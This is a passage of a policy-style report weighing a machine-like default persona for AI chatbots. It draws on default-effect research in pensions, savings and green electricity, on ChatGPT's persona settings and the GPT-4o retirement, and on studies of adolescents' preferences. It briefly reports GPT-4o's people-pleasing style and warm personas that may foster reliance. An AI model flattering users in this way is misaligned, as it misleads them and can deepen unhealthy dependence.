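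Jachimowicz and colleagues had run their own checks for publication bias. One common method fills gaps in the pattern of results with imaginary studies. It added eight studies and raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80, which would mean that the missing studies had found large effects. This is surprising, and such checks can mislead when studies differ as much as these do. Studies with over 1,000 participants did not find reliably smaller effects than the others, which is more reassuring because publication bias usually inflates small studies most. The true average for defaults may well be below 0.68, but none of these corrections shows that it is near zero.

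Some nudges may be effective even if the average effect is near zero, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post about the dispute on the statistics blog Replication Index, also questions the corrected average. About 91% of the published effects are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, under which so many positive results imply that many negative ones went unpublished. But the same data could arise if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. With a method that does not assume a bell curve, the blog's estimate for the positive results was 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This estimate leaves out nudges that backfired, so a regulator can't use it to predict the effect of the next nudge.

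*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the largest comparison with government practice, has even less to do with defaults. It compares 26 randomised trials of nudges from academic journals with 126 run by two American government "nudge units". Nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials, where the units had kept a record of every result.

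Sample size explains much of the gap. A typical treatment group had 484 people in the journal trials and about 10,000 in the government ones. A trial with 484 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. If a nudge adds 1.4 points, most trials of that size will miss it, and the few that find a significant effect will overestimate it by chance. If only those few are published, the published average will be much too high. In the final version of the study, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

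But DellaVigna and Linos deliberately left default changes out of the main comparison. Only one of the government trials had tested any, and they note that institutional constraints largely rule out such changes. The 1.4-point figure therefore describes letters, reminders and simpler forms, and should not be used to predict what happens when a company changes a chatbot's default persona. The warning about small trials does apply to research on defaults, since the smallest default study that Jachimowicz and colleagues included had only 51 participants.

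Newer reviews have mostly lowered the estimated effects of behavioural interventions in general. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and other methods. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a similar analysis of nudges alone, which covered 14 meta-analyses and about 30 million participants. The corrected average was indistinguishable from zero, but most of those meta-analyses were of poor quality, which limits what their combined result can show.

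A 2025 meta-analysis on meat consumption does separate defaults from other nudges. According to Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge*, it covered 78 attempts to get people in canteens and restaurants to eat less meat. Making the plant-based dish the default cut meat consumption by 54% on average, and no other kind of nudge with available data had a significant effect. Only 12 of the 78 attempts used defaults, so the 54% is uncertain, but it is still a reason not to assume that defaults work as poorly as posters and reminders.

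### A persona is felt in every reply

Most research on defaults concerns a single decision whose results come much later, if the person sees them at all. For example, a registered organ donor never learns how the donation turned out. By contrast, a user who dislikes an AI assistant's tone notices it from the first reply onward.

Jachimowicz and colleagues expected defaults to have less influence on people with strong preferences but lacked the data to test this. Two other findings support this expectation. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, a default had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. Chatbot users have weeks to reconsider their settings. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option, and that telling people about the nudge makes no difference. If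 both findings hold for personas, a machine-like default would mainly keep users who don't mind it.

Even a mild dislike of the default persona could lead many users to switch over time. If 2% of the remaining users switched away from a machine-like persona after each conversation and kept the new setting, 36% would still have the machine-like persona after 50 conversations. In practice the switching rate would probably fall, because the users who disliked the persona most would switch first.

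The canteen studies are a partial counterexample, because diners taste the default meal straight away. Longer trials even found larger reductions in meat, though this rests on few studies. But a diner who misses meat has to ask for it at every meal, while a chatbot user with a saved setting has to ask only once. Elgan's button resets at every use, so it would make a chatbot more like the canteen.

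## How long do default effects last, and who opts out?

A machine-like persona can protect users only while they keep it, and they may need to keep it for months or years. Most experiments on defaults record only one choice. Employers and electricity companies have much longer records, which show whether a default still has an effect after the first year and who has opted out by then.

### A pension plan that enrols people automatically

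In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a retirement savings plan that takes contributions out of their pay. Earlier recruits had to fill in a form or phone to join. By default, the company now put 3% of each new employee's pay into a money market fund, a low-risk investment. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) compared people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, when each group had worked there for three to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one.

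The default also influenced how much people saved. Among participants hired after the change, 76% contributed exactly 3%, compared with 11% of those hired before it. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of all the new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate, but stayed at 3% because the company had started them there. That is about a third of those who would have joined anyway. Partly for this reason, the average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% to 4.4% of pay. Although participation more than doubled, the average for all new employees, including those who saved nothing, rose only from about 2.7% to 3.8% of pay (the average contribution multiplied by the participation rate).

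A machine-like persona could have a similar side effect. Some users who would have told a warm assistant to drop the flattery but keep the jokes might never adjust a plain one.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues note in a book chapter on such plans that participation across the whole company had risen by only 11 points after fifteen months. Existing employees still had to sign up themselves. A law that required a machine-like persona only for new accounts would also take a long time to reach most users.

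### How a 49-point effect shrinks

The early pension studies mostly looked at people who had recently joined a company and were still there. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied longer-term effects at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant share of pay that would have produced the same savings by the end of the job, after counting the employer's contributions and subtracting withdrawals.

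Projecting forward from the first year, as earlier research had done, suggested that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of pay. The full calculation gave 0.6%, which is 77% less but still positive and statistically significant. Nine firms are a small sample, but several causes of the smaller effect also appear in larger datasets.

One cause is that employees who have to sign up often do so eventually, and those who already save tend to raise their contributions. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rising from about 25% in their first month to about 80% by the twentieth. Another cause is that people change jobs, some before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. At the nine firms, between 43% and 90% of new employees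 left within five years. Departing employees withdrew an average of 42% of their balances as cash.

To see how this adds up, suppose there are two groups of 100 workers. Each worker earns $40,000 a year, and those who save contribute 3%, or $1,200. The first-year participation rates are Madrian and Shea's, and the later ones are invented.

| Year | Savers among workers enrolled automatically | Savers among workers who must sign up | Difference | Extra savings that year |
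|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 37 | 49 | $58,800 |
| 2 | 86 | 60 | 26 | $31,200 |
| 3 | 86 | 75 | 11 | $13,200 |

If the first year's difference had lasted, the default would have produced $176,400 of extra savings over three years. It produced $103,200 because the other group caught up, while the number of savers in the automatically enrolled group stayed at 86 throughout. If all the workers then change jobs and withdraw 42% of their savings, about $59,900 of the difference is left, roughly a third of the $176,400.

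For comparison, *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018) puts the gain eight years after hiring at 4–5% of first-year pay, or $1,600 to $2,000 for a worker who started on $40,000.

A persona default could lose its effect in the same ways. Some users who start with a warm assistant will tone it down after a while, which narrows the difference between them and users who started with the machine-like setting, even if nobody leaves that setting. Other users might keep the machine-like setting on their main assistant but also talk to a companion app, much as workers left their pension contributions alone and later cashed them in. The main assistant's maker would count these users as a success. Users who switch to a different assistant also start again with whatever persona its maker has chosen.

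Choi and colleagues also found that workers were less passive than many economists had assumed. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month. Some of the other firms raised contributions by 1% of pay each year unless the employee objected. In 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third, well below the roughly 85% that earlier research had suggested.

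Acceptance was higher, at 60–63%, in a larger group of plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that the date of each increase may have been more noticeable to workers in their own sample. If so, people may also be more likely to reject a default they cannot help noticing. Under Elgan's plan, the machine-like persona would return at every use, giving users a new reason to reject it perhaps several times a day, compared with once a year for pension savers.

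### A savings default in Afghanistan

Comparing people hired in different years leaves some doubt about whether the groups were alike. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning defaults to 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Every employee got a savings account on their phone. By default, half contributed 5% of their salary each month and the other half contributed nothing. Anyone could change their rate by contacting the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text. A separate lottery determined whether the employer would add 0%, 25% or 50% of the amount the employee saved.

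After two months, 68% of employees who started at a 5% savings rate were saving, compared with 28% of those who started at zero. The 40-point difference was about as large as the effect of adding 50% to employees' savings. Employees knew that a lottery had set their starting rate, so they had little reason to read it as the company's advice. A default can therefore have a large effect even when people don't see it as a recommendation.

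Most who switched did so in the first three weeks, and by the end of February almost nobody was switching. Forgetfulness does not seem to explain why the rest stayed. When the researchers texted employees their current rate and the number to call to change it, only 6 of 224 switched. After a financial consultation, 54 of 469 switched, and the part most closely linked to switching was help with calculating what they would save at different rates. Employees who gave extra weight to the present were also more likely to stay at the default. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people stayed mainly because choosing a rate took thought and they kept putting it off.

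They model this with a person who gets a benefit v from switching, at a cost in effort c. Anything that happens later counts for less, by a factor β between 0 and 1. Because the benefit of saving always comes later, the two options look like this today:

value of switching today = βv − c

value of switching later = βv − βc

If v is 10, c is 4 and β is 0.7, switching today is worth 3 and switching later is worth 4.2, so the person decides to switch tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same, and someone who does not foresee this may never switch.

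A persona differs from a savings plan because the benefit of switching arrives with the next reply. Switching today is worth v − c, or 6, while switching later is worth β(v − c), or 4.2. The impatience that keeps people in a savings default would therefore push a user who wants a warmer assistant to switch at once. This extends the model beyond what the Afghan study tested, and it applies only to users who know they want the change. But it gives a reason to expect people who most dislike a persona default to leave it sooner than people who most dislike a pension default.

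The end of the experiment showed that inaction reveals little about what people want. After six months, the researchers withdrew the employer's contributions and made every employee decide whether to go on saving. Among those who had started at zero and never been offered a bonus, about a third said yes. Yet only one of the 161 people in that group had signed up in the first two pay periods. Some may have changed their minds, partly because of the consultations, but probably not all of them did. Similarly, if 90% of users kept a machine-like persona, that would not mean 90% would choose it if the assistant asked them.

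### Electricity customers who stayed for years

Green electricity gives the strongest evidence that a default can last. *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs* (Ebeling and Lotz, 2015) describes a German trial that randomly varied whether electricity buyers had to select the more expensive green option or found it already selected. About 7% bought green electricity when they had to select it and about 70% when it was already selected, according to Stanford University's *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*. The trial recorded what people bought, so it can't show how long they kept it.

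The longer record comes from two Swiss suppliers that moved their existing customers to renewable electricity, one in 2009 and the other in 2016, and let them opt out. Together they supplied about 234,000 households. According to the University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change*, the share of households on the conventional tariff fell from 97% to 15% at the first company, and 80% of households were still on the green tariff in the sixth year. At the second company, the conventional share fell from almost 99% to 11%. Small and medium-sized businesses were a little less likely to stay. At the first company, 71% of them were still on the green tariff in the sixth year.

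In *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021) describe the effects as largely stable for at least four years. They compared customers before and after the change, without a randomly chosen group that kept the old default. But so few households had chosen green electricity before the change that it is unlikely most would have switched without the new default.

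The Swiss result also weakens the worry that, if personas became opt-in, existing users would soon go back to the one they are used to. These customers had used conventional electricity for years, and most did not return to it even though the green tariff cost slightly more. However, electricity works the same on either tariff, while users notice a persona in every reply, so 80% after six years is more likely to be an upper limit for a machine-like default than a forecast.

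An electricity default in Germany has been less successful. The main local supplier automatically serves any household that has not chosen a contract, on a basic tariff that is usually among the most expensive, according to *The Power of Green Defaults* (Kaiser, Bernauer and colleagues, 2020). About two decades after Germany opened the market to competition, 28% of households were on this tariff, 41% had the same supplier but a different tariff, and 31% had switched to another company. The 28% is not the share who never left, because people who move home can be put on the basic tariff again. Still, most households had left the expensive default.

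### What remains when the default goes

ARI's plan would raise this question for every user who turned 18. The machine-like default would end then, and the user could have a warm assistant without asking a guardian. The default might still have an effect if several years with a plain assistant had formed a habit or a preference, but otherwise its protection would end at 18.

In Afghanistan, some of the effect lasted. When everyone had to make an active choice, 50% of those who had started at 5% chose to save, compared with 40% of those who had started at zero, so the original 40-point difference had shrunk to ten. Participation fell sharply once the employer's contributions ended, but many employees kept saving, and two years later the group that had started at 5% still had larger balances. Its members were also less likely to say they were too short of money to save. Some had apparently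 learned from six months of saving that they could afford it.

A laboratory experiment found no significant lasting effect. In *Defaults*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2024) had 412 people play a game in groups of four, drawing tokens from a shared pool for ten rounds. Taking too many left everyone worse off. For the first five rounds, some players saw a low default of 11 tokens, others saw a high default of 23, and a control group saw none. Players shown the high default took an average of 18.8 tokens, compared with 15.9 in the control group. Once the researchers removed the defaults, the groups no longer differed significantly.

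The restrained default had stopped working even earlier, reducing what players took in only the first two of the five rounds it was on screen. Players saw the results of their choices each round and could quickly try something else, which is closer to using a chatbot than to joining a pension plan. But five rounds give people little time to form a habit, and players could earn more money by taking more.

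The two experiments are consistent with each other if a default has a lasting effect only when people learn something from it. A teenager who finds that a plain assistant works well for homework might keep using one at 18, while one who has spent three years wishing it were friendlier probably would not. The savings and electricity studies can't show which reaction would be more common.

### Who leaves a default?

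A default can have its largest effect on the people most likely to opt out. When the company Madrian and Shea studied introduced automatic enrolment, participation among recent recruits rose by about 67 points in the lowest-paid group (from 13% to 80%) and by about 27 points in the highest-paid group (from 68% to 95%). The lowest-paid were also more likely to opt out, with 20% outside the plan compared with 5% of the highest-paid. The default still raised their participation more because few of them had signed up under the old rules.

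Having less money doesn't necessarily make people more responsive to defaults, either. In Afghanistan, the effect was about the same size at every salary level. *When a Nudge Isn't Enough*, a 2013 paper by Bronchetti and colleagues, describes a field experiment on low-income American taxpayers. Some could choose to put part of their tax refund into savings bonds, while for others part of the refund went into bonds unless they chose something else. The default made no difference to how much people saved, and the result was precise enough to rule out an effect even a fifth as large as the effect on participation found in pension studies. These taxpayers resembled the workers whom pension defaults affect most, but many of them had already planned how to spend the refund.

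Knowledge has a more consistent influence. In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (2021), Mrkva and colleagues analysed real retirement decisions and several experiments. They found that defaults and other nudges had larger effects on people who knew less about the subject, were less comfortable with numbers, or had lower incomes and less education. These people therefore benefited most from well-chosen defaults and were harmed most by badly chosen ones. With an AI assistant, the relevant knowledge would include whether a human-like mode exists, where to find it and what it is like to use. Someone who has never opened the settings menu may keep the machine-like persona even if they would enjoy the human-like one.

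Higher stakes weaken default effects but don't eliminate them. Starting employees at a 5% contribution instead of zero raised participation by 47 percentage points when the Afghan employer added nothing to their savings, and by 29 points when it added 50%. The difference shrank mainly because many more of the employees who started at zero signed up. Even so, 39% of those who started at zero and were offered the 50% bonus were still saving nothing after two months.

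Evidence is mixed on whether people's existing views predict who keeps a default. Ebeling and Lotz found that a county's support for the Green party predicted purchases of green electricity when people had to select it themselves, but not when it was already selected. Yet Kaiser and colleagues, who combined a large survey of German households with data on regional tariffs, found that people worried about climate change were the most likely to stay with a green default. Both findings can be true if people of all opinions initially accept a default and those who disagree with it are somewhat more likely to leave later.

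Some people never leave a default, and a mild preference for something else is often not enough to make them reject it. *Nudging the Poor and the Rich* (2020) compares the electricity contracts that Swiss households actually had with the ones they chose in a survey that offered the same options without a default. The default reduced greenhouse gas emissions, but poorer households often paid more than they were willing to. In the token game, too, the greedy default had its strongest effect on cooperative players, who would otherwise have taken less.

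People who are indifferent or uninformed generally stay with the default, while those who strongly want the alternative are the most likely to opt out. The exceptions are mostly people who would be better off with another option but don't realise it, or who find it too much trouble to work out what they want. A user who misses a friendly assistant and knows how to turn it back on would face neither obstacle.

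The case for making human-like personas opt-in is weaker if the users who most want them are also the most likely to be harmed by them. A similar problem arose when American banks had to make overdraft cover opt-in, because customers who often overdrew were especially likely to sign up.

New users may be an exception, partly because they have no earlier persona to lose. They may also lack a strong wish for a warm assistant, since that wish may come partly from having had one, just as some Afghan employees became keener on saving by doing it. A 13-year-old might keep a machine-like default for years because she never develops the preference that would make her switch, at least until a friend shows her the other setting.

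## Do people keep the persona an assistant starts with, and who wants a warmer one?

No AI company appears to have published the share of its users who change their assistant's persona. That figure would be the best test of whether most people would keep a machine-like default, since evidence about defaults in pension plans and electricity tariffs is only a rough guide to chatbots. Partial figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggest that few people change settings of this kind. A few studies have looked at who prefers a human-like assistant, and the largest suggests that many people would pick the warmer persona if shown both.

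### The settings on offer

OpenAI lists a Default persona for ChatGPT and six alternatives on its help pages: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users change persona by opening a profile menu, selecting "Personalization" and choosing from a list called "Base style and tone". The change applies to every conversation, including old ones, although a saved memory or a typed request can override it. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) describes further controls, added that December, that let users turn warmth, enthusiasm and emoji up or down.

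OpenAI calls the Default persona "clear and neutral", but it has plenty of human-like cues. In one of OpenAI's sample questions, a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour wonders whether they are overthinking it. The Default reply begins, "It's totally normal to start spiraling a bit", and later refers to "our brains", as if ChatGPT had one. The Efficient reply begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." It offers no sympathy, never uses "I" and doesn't claim to have a brain. It would satisfy most of ARI's four components, though it doesn't remind the user that ChatGPT is an automated system. ChatGPT users can therefore already opt in to something close to a machine-like persona. Under the proposal, that style would be the default and users would have to opt in to the human-like one.

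Other assistants had fewer options when ChatGPT's warmth controls came out. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is*, Claude had several preset styles and let users write their own, while Gemini, Grok and most other competitors allowed few changes. In June 2026, El Plural's *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* compared ways to adapt the replies of eight assistants, including Copilot, DeepSeek and Meta AI. Some had permanent settings, while others worked better with typed instructions. Persona changes are harder to count when users type them, because a company can easily log a menu choice but has to interpret a sentence such as "Stop being so cheerful."

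### How many people change them?

Technology broadcaster Kim Komando writes in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (2026) that most people have never opened ChatGPT's tone settings. This is plausible, but the nearest thing to a measurement is the share of responses that came from one persona, Nerdy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of their goblin mentions, making it the main source of ChatGPT's frequent references to goblins and gremlins. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026.

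The 2.5% is a share of responses, not of users. If users who chose Nerdy each sent three times as many messages as other users, they would have been about 0.8% of users. But Nerdy was one of seven alternatives to the default at the time, so the share of users who chose any alternative could have been several times higher than Nerdy's. The figure is consistent with 3% of users changing persona, and also with 15%.

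Traits trained into one persona can also appear in another, which is a problem for any company that wants to offer two personas from one model. OpenAI rewarded playful language only when the model was using the Nerdy persona, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. Similarly, if a company trained a model to be affectionate in human-like mode, some of that affection could appear in the machine-like default for users who had never opted in.

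According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature had chosen to let it use their connected data without asking each time. Citing that figure, OpenAI made this the default for new health connections in September 2026 for users who had not changed their general settings. Warm personas may also have become the default because they were popular, so inertia may not be the only reason users keep them.

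### What happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI changed the default persona for hundreds of millions of people at once by replacing GPT-4o, known for its people-pleasing style, with GPT-5, which many users found colder. This was a natural experiment in how people respond to a new default, though nobody planned it as research.

Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. On 8 August, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, an option free users did not get. He said OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to keep older models (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

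GPT-4o's return lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some subscribers had wanted GPT-4o back because they needed time to move creative work elsewhere and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models had better personalities and more tone settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, partly over the successor's comparatively cold personality.

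The 0.1% figure doesn't show that only one user in a thousand cares about warmth. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), only paying subscribers had a menu for choosing models, and some older models required the more expensive plans. If 5% of users could select GPT-4o, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Users also had to pick it from the menu instead of accepting the current model, so the figure leaves out anyone who preferred GPT-4o but didn't bother to switch or didn't know it was there. The figure is also a daily count, so on most days it would miss someone who used GPT-4o once a week. By January, some people who liked GPT-4o had probably cancelled their subscriptions or settled for the Friendly persona.

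If the 0.1% applied to all of the more than 800 million people using ChatGPT in late 2025, about 800,000 of them were choosing GPT-4o every day. The number would be lower if the 0.1% referred only to people who used ChatGPT on a given day.

The protests are also an imperfect measure of how people react to a colder tone, because a proper test would have changed the persona and kept the model. GPT-5 was a different model with different strengths, and people who used GPT-4o for fiction may have missed its writing more than its sympathy. The launch also went badly. Altman said in his announcement that the system for choosing between GPT-5's models had broken for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber."

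The episode gives the opt-in proposal some support, because most paying users seem to have stayed with the new default even though they could select a warmer model from a menu. But GPT-5 still used "I" and was conversational. A persona that met ARI's four components would be a much bigger change, and probably a less popular one.

Users can also change a default by complaining about it. OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In January 2026 it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) describes another change that May, which made answers more personalised and reduced gratuitous emoji. Axios thought the change could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT. Users who never opened the settings got a different persona several times in a year. If a company voluntarily adopted a machine-like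 default, the users who disliked it most would press for a warmer one, and the company might give way even if no other users had asked.

### A default effect inside ChatGPT

OpenAI's figures on reasoning models are better evidence of how much a default matters in a chatbot. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, so it is slower but better at hard questions. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted one had to choose it from a menu. GPT-5 added an automatic router, which OpenAI said selected a model based on how complex the question was, what tools it needed and whether the user had asked the model to think hard.

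Within days, Altman reported that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), who quoted the figures, remarked on how few people had used the old menu.

The increases are at least 6 percentage points for free users and 17 for subscribers. They only approximate the effect of the default, because everyone got the router at about the same time and some people were trying out a new product. The router also sent only some questions to the reasoning model, so a default that applied to every question would have produced a larger increase. Before the router, more than 99% of free users did not use a reasoning model on a typical day, even though these models were among the most useful things ChatGPT offered. Some had no hard questions to ask, but many had probably never learned what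 the menu was for.

OpenAI later went back to the old arrangement. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 the company stopped routing questions automatically for users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. Their questions then went to a fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026. If use of reasoning models then fell back towards its old level, that would confirm the default effect, but OpenAI does not seem to have released the later figures.

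Cost may not have been the only reason for the reversal. The Decoder suggests that most users did not want to wait for slow answers, and notes that OpenAI had already added a button to cut the thinking short. Users notice slowness in the reply itself, as they do tone. The router could raise the use of reasoning models, but it couldn't make people like waiting. A machine-like default might similarly keep people on a persona they found unpleasant until the company reversed it. However, people care more about personas than about reasoning models, and there was no user revolt in 2025 over the loss of a reasoning model.

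### What adolescents and parents chose when they saw both

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed people two styles side by side and asked which they preferred. Figures on menus can't show what people would choose if they knew their options, so this comparison helps fill the gap. The participants were 284 pairs of American adolescents and parents, recruited online. The adolescents were 11 to 15 years old, and 94% had used an AI chatbot before.

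Each person read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. In the relational version, the chatbot wrote things like "I hate that happened to you" and "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the transparent version, it mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings, avoided "I" and referred to what many students go through. The transparent version is close to the default that ARI wants for minors. Both chatbots encouraged the student to talk to the group, and the conversations were almost the same length (175 and 179 words).

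Among the 253 adolescents who expressed a view, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Among 264 parents choosing for their child, the shares were 53.4%, 28.8% and 17.8%. These percentages leave out people who were unsure and those who did not want to talk to either chatbot, a group that included 27 adolescents. Among all the adolescents, about 60% preferred the relational chatbot.

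The parents' answers matter because ARI's plan would have a guardian control the setting. Parents were more cautious than their children, but over half preferred the relational chatbot. If they acted on that preference, many would switch the human-like persona on.

The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
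| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | No |

The raw averages are hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful. That conclusion would support a machine-like default, since minors would lose nothing useful, but it rests on the difference in helpfulness not being significant (p = 0.082, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. Given how much the ratings varied, it is also at least three times its standard error (a measure of how far an average is likely to be off by chance), so a simple comparison of the averages would have found a clear difference.

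This is probably because the statistical models adjusted for characteristics such as age. Unless researchers rescale age first, such a model can estimate the gap for an imaginary participant aged zero. The result for human-likeness looks odd in the same way. Its gap was nearly as large as the gap for emotional closeness, but its test statistic was only 5, compared with 94. It is safer to assume that the adolescents did find the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful, though they still rated it well above the middle of the scale.

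### Were the adolescents who preferred it more vulnerable?

Kim and colleagues also measured the adolescents' wellbeing, mostly on scales where 50 is the average for a reference population and the standard deviation is 10. Those who preferred the relational chatbot averaged 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 44.9 for those who preferred the transparent one. Their stress was higher too, at 55.8 compared with 51.6. Their parents rated family relationships lower, at 46.6 compared with 51.9. These adolescents also had worse friendships than those who liked both chatbots equally, but not reliably worse than those who preferred the transparent one. Parent-reported symptoms of depression did not differ significantly.

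These results fit the worry that the people who most want a human-like assistant are the most vulnerable, but an anxiety score of 51.3 is close to average. The group that preferred the transparent chatbot was the unusual one, because its members were calmer than most people their age. There were only about 35 of them, so their averages are uncertain.

If anxiety scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 19% of the adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot would score above 60, compared with about 7% of those who preferred the transparent one. Anxious adolescents would be overrepresented among those who opted in, but most who opted in would not be especially anxious, so a rule that treated opting in as a warning sign would be wrong about most of them.

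The associations do not show that anxiety or family trouble causes adolescents to prefer human-like chatbots. Using such chatbots might make some adolescents more withdrawn, or something else, such as parenting style, might affect both these problems and the preference. Kim and colleagues checked whether earlier use of chatbots and companion apps explained the pattern. The results for anxiety and family relationships remained, but the one for stress became weaker. Only a study that followed adolescents over time could work out which came first.

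The participants also read conversations instead of having them. An adolescent who enjoys reading "I'm proud you're thinking about trying again" once might find it grating, or grow fonder of it, if a chatbot repeated it every night. Choosing between two transcripts is also easier than switching from a machine-like default, since an adolescent would have to find the setting and perhaps persuade a parent.

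The two conversations differed in more than their human-like cues. The relational chatbot asked whether the student wanted to talk, praised the student's courage and insisted that the student's ideas mattered. A chatbot could do all that without saying that it cared or was proud. The transparent chatbot gave less praise and cited what "research shows", so some adolescents may have preferred the relational one because it was more encouraging. A third conversation that was just as encouraging but claimed no feelings would have shown how much of the preference depends on the cues that a machine-like default would remove.

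### Does loneliness make people want a human-like assistant?

The usual explanation for findings like these is a theory of anthropomorphism that the psychologist Nicholas Epley and two colleagues published in 2007. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) summarises three things that, according to the theory, make people more likely to see human qualities in something that is not human: having ideas about people that come readily to mind and seem to fit, wanting to understand and predict what the thing will do, and lacking connection with other people. A candidate who comes home from a bad interview to an empty flat would be more likely to feel that someone is behind an assistant's "I believe in you" than a candidate who has just told three friends about it.

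The theory is about what people see in a machine. Using it to predict which machine they would choose requires an extra assumption, that lonely people will seek out whatever most resembles company. Without that assumption, the theory could still count against a machine-like default, but for a different reason. Lonely users might see a person even in plain replies, so removing the human-like cues would protect them less than other users.

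Some evidence supports the theory. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which lonelier people anthropomorphised chatbots more, trusted them more and felt more emotionally connected to them. Kim and colleagues cite a study of Danish high-school students in which those who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than those who did not use chatbots. In Kim and colleagues' own experiment, however, social isolation, the most direct measure of loneliness, predicted adolescents' preference for the relational chatbot less well than anxiety and poor family relationships did. Adolescents who preferred that chatbot were somewhat more isolated on average, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The isolation scale was designed for adults, which may have weakened the result.

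One experiment is weak evidence against the theory. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 adults at fairs, shops and other public places. Half read that an AI companion called Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and half read that it was a program without either. Everyone then chatted with Jackie for 15 minutes and rated its potential as a companion. Most were sceptical. People who had read that Jackie had a mind thought it somewhat more capable of closeness, but no better at helping them to grow or find meaning.

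Banks and Li then looked at two rival predictions about the link between seeing a mind in a chatbot and seeing it as a potential companion. If people use AI to compensate for missing relationships, the link should be stronger among people who are doing badly. If AI companionship works more like other social opportunities, which often go to people who already have plenty, the link should be stronger among people who are doing well. Loneliness made almost no difference to the link. Among people who felt their lives had meaning, those who thought AI could plan and reason were more likely to see Jackie as an enriching companion, but this was not true of people with less sense of purpose.

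The difference between people with more and less sense of purpose looks like the opposite of compensation, but it may well be chance, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.116) and was the largest of eight that Banks and Li tested. A sample of 46 is also too small to rule out a moderate effect of loneliness. Only two participants regularly used an AI companion, and lonely people who agree to try a chatbot at a fair may be quite different from those who look for a companion app at home.

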